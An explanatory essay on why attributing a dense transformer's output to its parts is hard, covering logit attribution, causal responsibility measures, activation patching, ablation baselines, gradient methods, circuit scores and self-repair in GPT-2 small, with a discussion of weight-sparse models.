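# Why it is hard to say which parts of a dense transformer produced an answer, and how sparsity could help

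## How a transformer computes an answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Given a piece of text, it computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The computation consists mostly of multiplications and additions with learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to use this record to identify the internal parts behind a particular output and explain what each of them does. This is hard for ordinary transformers because nearly all of their weights take part in every prediction. One possible remedy, which a group at OpenAI described in 2025, is to train networks in which most weights are exactly zero.

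Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested their models on small Python tasks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One task is to close a string with the correct quotation mark. Python lets a programmer open a string with a double or a single quotation mark, but the same mark must close it. After `print("hello`, the right continuation is `")`, while `')` would leave the string open.

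### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

The counts below are for GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny compared with current models, but it uses the standard transformer architecture.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt becomes three tokens: `print`, `("` and `hello`. The opening bracket and quotation mark share a token, and so do the closing mark and bracket, so the model chooses between `")` and `')` in a single prediction. The network stores a vector of 768 learned numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The prompt is now three vectors, one per token position.

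These vectors pass through 12 layers (the much larger GPT-3 has 96). Each layer consists of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate, but which does no processing itself. In the paper's terms, which are now common, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

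### Attention heads

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. To compute its output at the last position, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position up to and including that one, divides each result by the square root of 64, and converts these scores into positive fractions that add up to one. It then averages the value vectors, weighted by these fractions. A fourth matrix converts the average into a vector of 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

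Queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. They also point out that letting each head add its own vector gives the same result as the usual implementation, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. We can therefore write down each head's output separately.

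In the example, the model makes its prediction at the position of `hello`. The stream there starts as the embedding of `hello`, which contains no information about the quotation mark. Attention is the only operation that connects positions, so one or more heads must bring in whatever the model uses to tell `("` from `('`. Such a head would need a query at `hello` that matches the key at the quotation mark's position, and a value at that position that differs between the two kinds of mark.

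### MLP neurons

An MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units, called neurons, as the stream has dimensions, which here makes 3,072. A neuron multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the stream by an incoming weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity, which leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation on this input. The neuron then multiplies each of its 768 outgoing weights by the activation and adds the results to the stream. A neuron with suitable incoming weights could have a high activation at `("` and one near zero at `('`.

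An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add, so it too can be separated into each neuron's contribution. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, but Elhage and colleagues had far less success explaining them than explaining attention heads. They left MLP layers out of most of the models in their 2021 analysis for simplicity.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

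After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The product with a token's column is a single number, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a logit means little by itself and only differences count. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) spells out. If the logit of `")` exceeds that of `')` by 2, the double mark is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

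The usual training measure of how wrong a prediction was is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit of this measure, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Gao and colleagues use 0.15 nats as the standard threshold for performing a task like the quotation-mark task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. Ordinary text is much less predictable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that GPT-2 small averages 3.10 nats per token on a collection of web pages, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, averages 2.56. A model would have the same losses if it spread its probability evenly over about 22 and 13 tokens respectively, always including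 the right one.

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower this average. Arranging the weights so that a person could follow them does not lower it unless the predictions also improve.

### The answer as a sum

Because every part of the network adds to the stream and nothing overwrites it, the stream vector at the final position after the last layer is a plain sum:

r_final = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

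The unembedding is a linear operation, so one can multiply each item by the column u_w of a candidate token w separately and add up afterwards:

logit(w) = embedding · u_w + Σ (head output · u_w) + Σ (MLP output · u_w)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and extends it to single neurons, whose terms are activation times outgoing weights times u_w. Such a term is usually called the component's direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the method as the way to isolate one layer or head. For GPT-2 small, the formula has about 37,000 terms, one for each of the 144 heads and 36,864 neurons and one for the embedding, leaving aside some constants.

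To compare the two quotation marks, we replace u_w with the column for `")` minus the column for `')`. Each term then measures how far a component moves the prediction toward the double mark, and is negative if the component moves it toward the single mark. If one head contributed +3, one neuron −0.5 and everything else together −0.5, the double mark's score would be 2 higher than the single mark's.

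Layer normalization complicates this. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, and once more before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream vector x:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the 768 numbers, σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant to avoid division by zero), and γ and β are learned constants, one pair for each dimension. Newer models such as Llama 2 often use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the mean. One can merge the subtraction and the constants into the neighbouring matrices, but not the division, because σ depends on the whole vector. In a single run, σ is a fixed number that divides every term equally, so the terms still add up to the logit. It is harder to work out what the logit would have been without a certain head, because removing the head's output changes σ, which rescales all the other terms.

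Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they computed the head's term using σ from the actual run, then compared it with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from r_final and recomputed the normalization. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two figures differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the change. They then replaced σ with a constant throughout the network, one normalization at a time, with a little further training so the model could recover. The discrepancy disappeared, and the loss ended up 0.07 nats higher than in a copy that had the same further training but kept its normalization. In a standard model, then, a head's term is only a rough estimate of how much the head's direct contribution changes the logit.

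The formula also presupposes plain addition, which some recent models have given up. The residual connection had kept its original form for a decade when *mHC* (2025) proposed a stable way to run several streams in parallel and mix them at each layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of open models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, uses this design. Its update rule is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

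where X_l holds the parallel streams, F_l is the layer, and the matrices A_l, B_l and C_l, which the model computes afresh for each input, govern how the streams feed the layer, mix with one another and take up its output. By the time an early output reaches the end, every later mixing matrix has multiplied it, so the simple sum above no longer holds as written. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

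### Why the terms are not independent

Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones, because a transformer computes them in order and each layer reads a stream that already contains what the earlier layers wrote. An earlier output can enter a later attention head through the query or key, which changes where the head takes information from, or through the value, which changes the information itself. It can also be part of the input to any later neuron.

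Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Some heads in its second layer, which they named induction heads, continue repeated text by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the attended token's logit. They can find the right place only because a head in the first layer has written, at each position, which token came just before it. The first-layer head contributes to the prediction through the second-layer head's keys, so the formula counts this contribution as part of the second-layer head's large term in the logit.

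The Python prompt has the same structure. Suppose a neuron in the first layer responds to `("` at that token's position, and a later attention head carries the result to `hello`. The neuron writes to the stream at `("`, but the sum for r_final covers only the stream at `hello`. The neuron therefore has no term of its own in that sum and contributes to it only through the head's output.

Terms can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in a four-layer transformer. The erased output still appears in the sum as a contribution, and the output that erases it appears as a contribution of the opposite sign.

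### What "dense" means

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language companion to the work of Gao and colleagues, describes a dense network as one where each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In a transformer, these connections run through the stream. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights, one for each dimension of the stream, and 768 outgoing ones. Almost none of these 1,536 weights is zero. An MLP layer of 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million such weights, and the twelve layers together have 57 million. The attention heads add another 28 million.

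Since every neuron writes to all 768 dimensions and every later neuron reads all of them, a neuron in the last layer takes input from each of the 33,792 neurons in the eleven layers below, and from every attention head in those layers and its own. Most of these influences may be slight on a given prompt, but hardly any is exactly zero. The term "dense" refers to the weights. Gao and colleagues also count the mixture-of-experts designs that many large models now use as dense, because almost all of their weights are nonzero, even though each token passes through only a fraction of the network.

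For `print("hello`, the model's preference for `")` over `')` is therefore a sum of about 37,000 numbers. We can inspect all of them, but nearly every one depends on others the network computed earlier. Which of these numbers produced the answer?

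## What it means for a component to be responsible for an answer

Asking whether a component is responsible for an answer can mean asking how much it added to the answer's logit, whether the answer would have changed without it, whether it would have been enough alone, or what share of the credit it should get. A component that ranks first on one of these measures can score zero on another, yet papers call all of them "attribution". *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) still describes attributing a language model's outputs to its internal computations as an open problem.

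A network of three components is enough to show the differences. Suppose it gives a certain answer whenever its components' contributions add up to more than 1. On one prompt, components A and B each contribute 0.9 and C contributes 0.3. Removing a component sets its contribution to zero and, unlike in a real transformer, doesn't change the other two contributions.

### Direct contribution, necessity and sufficiency

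The contributions add up to 2.1, so the direct shares of A, B and C are 43, 43 and 14 percent. Direct logit attribution produces figures like these.

A component is necessary if the answer changes when we ablate it. Without A the sum is 1.2, without B it is also 1.2, and without C it is 1.8. The sum stays above 1 each time, so the answer doesn't change and no component is necessary. A component is sufficient if the answer stays the same when we ablate all the others. None of the three exceeds 1 alone, so none is sufficient. Neither test identifies a responsible component, although the answer plainly came from these three, and any two of them are enough to produce it.

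The direct shares don't show this, because they don't depend on the threshold. If the threshold were 1.5, the shares would still be 43, 43 and 14 percent. But A and B would now both be necessary, and C would be irrelevant, because removing C would never change the answer, whichever other components we removed.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Necessity is the same idea as the lawyer's but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates where it fails with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet we want to call her throw the cause. (Transformers have their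 own Billys, backup heads that do a job only when another head fails to.)

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition in 2001, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, a setting of some other variables, under which the outcome depends on X. Changing X must undo the outcome. With X in place the outcome must hold, even if we return any of the variables on the path from X to the outcome to their actual values.
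3. X contains nothing superfluous.

For Suzy, the contingency is that Billy does not throw. Billy's throw fails the second condition because, if Suzy does not throw and we set the variable "Billy's rock hits" back to its actual value (no), the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

In the three-component network, A, B and C are all actual causes. C is a cause because removing it would change the answer if B were absent, since A and C together reach 1.2 but A alone reaches only 0.9. Halpern's stricter 2015 revision lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, no single component is a cause, but each pair is, so each component is "part of a cause".

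Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no concept into a graded one. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 6 to 5, every winning vote has responsibility 1. In our network, removing one other component makes any of the three decisive, so each has responsibility 1/2. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility. The measure also reflects fault tolerance, since a system whose parts all have low responsibility can lose several of them and still work. At 1,001 votes to 0, each voter has responsibility 1/501. If a dense network has thousands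 of components that push the answer the same way, each could have similarly low responsibility.

A degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies we allow. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. If the larger polluter could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause under any version of the definition. If the larger one could have dumped 50, the original version makes the smaller one a cause as well. C is in the same position as the smaller polluter when the threshold is 1.5. C makes no difference if A and B are each either fully present or absent, but with A at 0.5, the sum is 1.7 with C and 1.4 without it.

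### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To apply it here, we add the components one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the average change in the output when it joins. Suppose there are three components, and any two are enough to produce the answer but one is not. In each of the six possible orders, the answer appears when the second component joins. Each component is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

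That is the Shapley value for the answer. For the sum, each component adds the same amount in any order, so its Shapley value is that amount, and the shares are again 43, 43 and 14 percent. The shares therefore depend as much on which output we choose as on which formula we use.

The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility can disagree. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group of changes that would alter the outcome, not on how many such groups a player belongs to. Suppose three components contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the threshold is 1. The first can produce the answer alone, while the other two can only produce it together. All three have responsibility 1/2, but their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

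| Contributions and threshold | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3; above 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3; above 1.5 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6; above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct share | 43%, 43%, 14% | 43%, 43%, 14% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Necessary | none | first two | none |
| Sufficient alone | none | none | first |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value for the answer | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

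(Every component here is either fully present or absent.)

None of this is practical for a whole transformer. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out, a complete causal account of n components requires one run for every subset of them, which is 2ⁿ runs. GPT-2 small has 37,008 heads and neurons, so the number of runs would have more than 11,000 digits. Researchers therefore test components one at a time, test a few chosen groups, or approximate.

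### Activation patching

The usual test, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which we can apply to the quotation-mark task. We take `print("hello` as the clean prompt and `print('hello` as the corrupted one. We run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations. Then we run it on the clean prompt but overwrite one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head at `hello`, with the saved value. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. We measure the effect of the patch as the drop in the logit of `")` minus the logit of `')`, and repeat this for every component of interest.

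Copying a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising. It tests whether the component's normal activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a later component fires only when both of its inputs are present, noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. If one input is enough, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising just one doesn't break it.

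If we record only whether the answer appears, neither noising nor denoising one component at a time detects any contribution in the three-component network. Noising one component leaves a sum of at least 1.2, so the answer still appears, and denoising one, starting from zero everywhere, gives at most 0.9, so it doesn't. If we record the sum instead, it changes by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three components, whether we noise or denoise them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference because many components usually contribute and no single one is decisive, so a measure with a threshold can hide real contributors or give all the credit to whichever one pushes the total past the threshold. Probabilities have a milder form of this problem, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

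Denoising is also a weaker test of sufficiency than the "keep only this" test above. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the information the head copied. If we kept the neuron and ablated the head, the model would no longer produce the answer.

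Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of `")` and `')` equally, because the string has to be closed either way. Patching would miss this neuron, because its activation is the same in both runs and it has no effect on the logit difference. Yet the model may be unable to produce either token without it.

### What to put in a component's place

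An ablation also needs a replacement value, and each choice poses a different question about the component:

- Zero ablation: what if it wrote nothing?
- Mean ablation: what if it wrote what it writes on average over a set of prompts?
- Resample ablation: what if it had seen another prompt, drawn at random?
- Counterfactual ablation: what if it had seen this prompt with one relevant detail changed?

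Suppose that A contributes 0.9 on every prompt, while the contributions of B and C average zero. Mean ablation leaves A at 0.9, so A gets no credit. Either B or C is now sufficient alone, with sums of 0.9 + 0.9 and 0.9 + 0.3. The Shapley values change from 1/3 each to 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Both sets of values are valid, but with the zero baseline a component gets credit for everything it writes, while with the mean baseline it gets credit only for how its output on this prompt differs from its average.

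The replacement value can also disrupt later computation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes the component's information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts a value that gives later layers false information or that they never received in training. Zero is probably such a value in many cases. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. A mean can be unnatural too. For example, a neuron whose activation is 2 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never takes.

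To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. They tested this on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John visit a store, Mary hands an apple to someone, and the model correctly completes the sentence with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. By this measure, most of a component's apparent importance under the standard ablations on this task is an effect of the replacement. The methods also rank components differently. The correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which changed only the names in the sentence, was 0.91 for the best constant,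 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

The baseline affects how large a circuit appears to be. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation of everything outside a circuit and finds that the circuit needs more components to keep its performance under zero ablation.

### Estimating effects with gradients

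Patching takes one run per component. Gradients give an estimate for all components at once. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as we nudge the activation, and a single backward pass through the network computes it everywhere. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the change that a patch would make:

estimated effect of component n = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

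Here x is the original prompt, x′ the other one, and L the measured output, such as the logit difference. The estimate is exact if L is a straight-line function of the activation, but it can fail badly otherwise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

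Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the average gradient is 1/2 and the change in x is 2, so x gets a credit of 1. The credits of all inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The original method attributes outputs to inputs, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends it to internal neurons. If we move just one activation and hold everything before and beside it fixed, the integral equals the effect of patching that activation, so the method differs from patching only when it moves many activations together.

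Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs still rest on assumptions, because they fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The Shapley value, which averages over many paths, can assign credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

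The three-component network shows the same disagreement. If we replace its sharp threshold with a steep smooth curve, so that gradients exist, all three contributions have the same gradient at every point of the line. Integrated gradients therefore split the credit for the answer 43, 43 and 14 percent. The split is the same with a threshold of 1.5, so C gets 14 percent of the credit even though removing it never changes the answer, whether or not other components have already been removed.

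RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take this coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit backward through a network by fixed rules. For a transformer, the rules treat certain quantities from the actual run as constants:

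- In layer normalization, the divisor σ is frozen at its actual value.
- In attention, the fractions that determine where a head takes information from are frozen.
- In an MLP neuron, the nonlinearity becomes multiplication by the ratio of output to input.

For example, when the total input to GPT-2's GELU nonlinearity is 1, its output is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08. An ordinary gradient uses 1.08, while RelP uses 0.84. In the many newer models that multiply two signals in each MLP neuron, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. RelP changes only the backward pass. In the paper's tests, its results track activation patching much more closely than plain gradients do.

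RelP treats the attention fractions as constants, so a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends gets no credit through that head. One example is the first-layer head in an induction circuit, which contributes through the later head's keys. Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to layer-wise relevance propagation, which is that it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious fault in a method for ranking inputs, but it matters less for internal components, because there we want to know how the network computes the function.

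### Scoring a whole circuit

Once a method has ranked the components, researchers usually keep the top ones as a candidate circuit and test the group by intervention. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores. Let m be the logit of the right token minus that of a wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit at its mean, C̄ is the model with the circuit itself at its mean and the rest intact, and ∅ is the model with everything at its mean. With E for the average over a set of prompts,

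faithfulness = E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

completeness = E[m(C̄, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the answer. Completeness tests whether the rest of the model could produce it without the circuit, and is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. Suppose three components contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the baseline is zero for each, and the score depends on whether the answer appears. The first component alone is a circuit with a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, which shows what faithfulness misses: the other two components can produce the answer without it.

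More than one circuit can have perfect scores. In the original network, with the same baseline and score, any two of A, B and C form a perfect circuit. If m is the sum, A and B have a faithfulness of 0.86 and a completeness of 0.14, while A and C have 0.57 and 0.43. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

### One prompt and many

Philosophers distinguish actual causality, as in "his smoking caused his cancer", from type causality, as in "smoking causes cancer". Attribution on one prompt is a claim about actual causality. Saying that a head "copies the quotation mark" is a claim about type causality, so it needs evidence from other prompts. Averages such as the two scores above fall between the two, because they cover more than one prompt but only the chosen ones. A neuron that is essential on one prompt in a hundred hardly affects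 them.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) reports that ablating five attention heads in a model with about 7 billion weights damaged arithmetic with clock times much more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. This repair does not establish that the head carries the instruction to add. When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from a prompt that also asked for subtraction. The head passes on something about the context that the model needs, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it is the operation.

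A positive result has to come from the same kind of test. Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then rescaled a single high-scoring neuron on 50 questions of that form, and could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This supports a claim about the neuron's role in state-capital questions, but not about what it does in other text.

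### Is there one right notion?

Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of actual cause is correct, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful. The same holds for attribution, and different uses call for different definitions. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by deleting one part needs to know which parts are necessary. An engineer who worries about failures would look at degrees of responsibility, and someone who has to divide a total exactly would choose the Shapley value or integrated gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) support this view mathematically in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They advise defining the task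 first. *Matryoshka Attribution* takes this approach by letting the user choose a loss and learning the ranking of components that minimizes it.

The same theorem supports a preference for interventions, because Bilodeau and colleagues also find that, once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can beat more complex methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls causal methods such as patching and ablation the gold standard for locating behaviour in a model. Developers of faster methods also treat them as the standard. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge RelP by its agreement with activation patching, and Arora and colleagues evaluate their circuits by ablation in the original model. An intervention also gives a prediction that anyone with the weights can check, whereas a term in a sum may belong to an output that a later layer erases.

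Interventions can mislead even when the baseline is well chosen. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching one direction within an activation can change the output through a pathway dormant in ordinary runs, so a successful patch may not reveal the mechanism the model actually used. Researchers also have no agreed standard for combining different kinds of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims.

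Interventions still provide the stronger evidence, even if there is more than one valid question about responsibility. "This head is responsible for the answer" is too vague to test until we specify what value replaces the head's output, which prompts we use and which output we measure. Testing remains difficult because there are so many possible interventions. In the three-component network, the answer changes only when we remove two components at once, so we would need to test pairs, and GPT-2 small has about 685 million pairs of heads and neurons.

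## Many paths at once, and why removing a part can mislead

In the quotation-mark example, a neuron that responds to `("` can affect the answer only through a later head that carries its result to `hello`. A route like this, from an embedding to a logit through particular components, is a path. Elhage and colleagues obtain paths by multiplying out the network's equations. Take a transformer with one attention layer of 12 heads and no MLPs, write h₁ to h₁₂ for what the heads do to the stream, and hold the attention fractions fixed. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the computation is

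W_U (1 + h₁ + … + h₁₂) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U h₁ W_E + … + W_U h₁₂ W_E

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which passes the embedding along unchanged. Each of the 13 terms on the right is one path, and each additional layer multiplies the number of paths.

### Counting the paths

In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can skip attention or go through one of 12 heads, and can then skip the MLP or go through it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths in total. This count treats each MLP as a single unit and ignores token positions, although each head on a path can take its input from any earlier position. It also leaves out influence through queries and keys. The paths through MLPs are routes that influence can take, but we can't compute their contributions separately and add them up, because an MLP's nonlinearity acts on the sum of everything that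 reaches it.

Most of these paths carry almost nothing. The average path goes through 17 of the 24 attention and MLP layers, and the signal usually shrinks on the way. Suppose, for illustration, that every head and every MLP layer passes on a tenth of what it receives. A path with 17 steps then carries 10⁻¹⁷ of the original signal. A path with two steps carries a hundredth, but there are 11,298 such paths. If they all pushed the same way, they would add up to 113 times the path that skips every layer. If their signs were random, most of them would cancel, but their sum would still typically be about as large as that direct path. Deleting all the two-step paths could therefore change the answer, even though deleting any one of them would make no visible difference.

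Real networks are less uniform than this. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on image classifiers with residual streams that found most of the effective paths were short. But ablation affects many paths at once. Removing one head from GPT-2 small cuts every path through it, a thirteenth of the total, and changes the input to every later layer.

### Redundancy, overdetermination and self-repair

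A network is redundant for a task if it has more components that can do the task than the task requires, whether or not the spare ones are active. An answer is overdetermined if the components active on a particular prompt contribute more than the answer needs. The earlier network with contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and a threshold of 1 is an example. Self-repair occurs when we remove a component and later components change their outputs in a way that partly makes up for the loss.

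Overdetermination misleads us only if we record whether the answer appears, not if we record the sum. Self-repair distorts the sum as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where DE is the component's direct effect, the term it has in the sum for the correct token's logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the network have then made up 0.3. In the overdetermined network, removing a component that contributes 0.9 changes both quantities by −0.9, so self-repair is zero.

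### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification. Li and Janson later used the same task to compare ablation methods. If Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink, the model should name "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

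Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

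Most classes had several members, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Repeating the path patching on the ablated model showed other heads writing the name to the output. The researchers labelled the top eight "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

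In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups take over in the same model. Removing the three name movers lowered the difference between the two names' logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after the ablation lowered the difference by a further 0.57, so their response supports the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

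Another part of the recovery came from two heads that work against the answer. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair on this task to them. They suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they suppress the answer less when the name movers are removed.

### The Hydra effect

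Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so favours networks that can work without them. But McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

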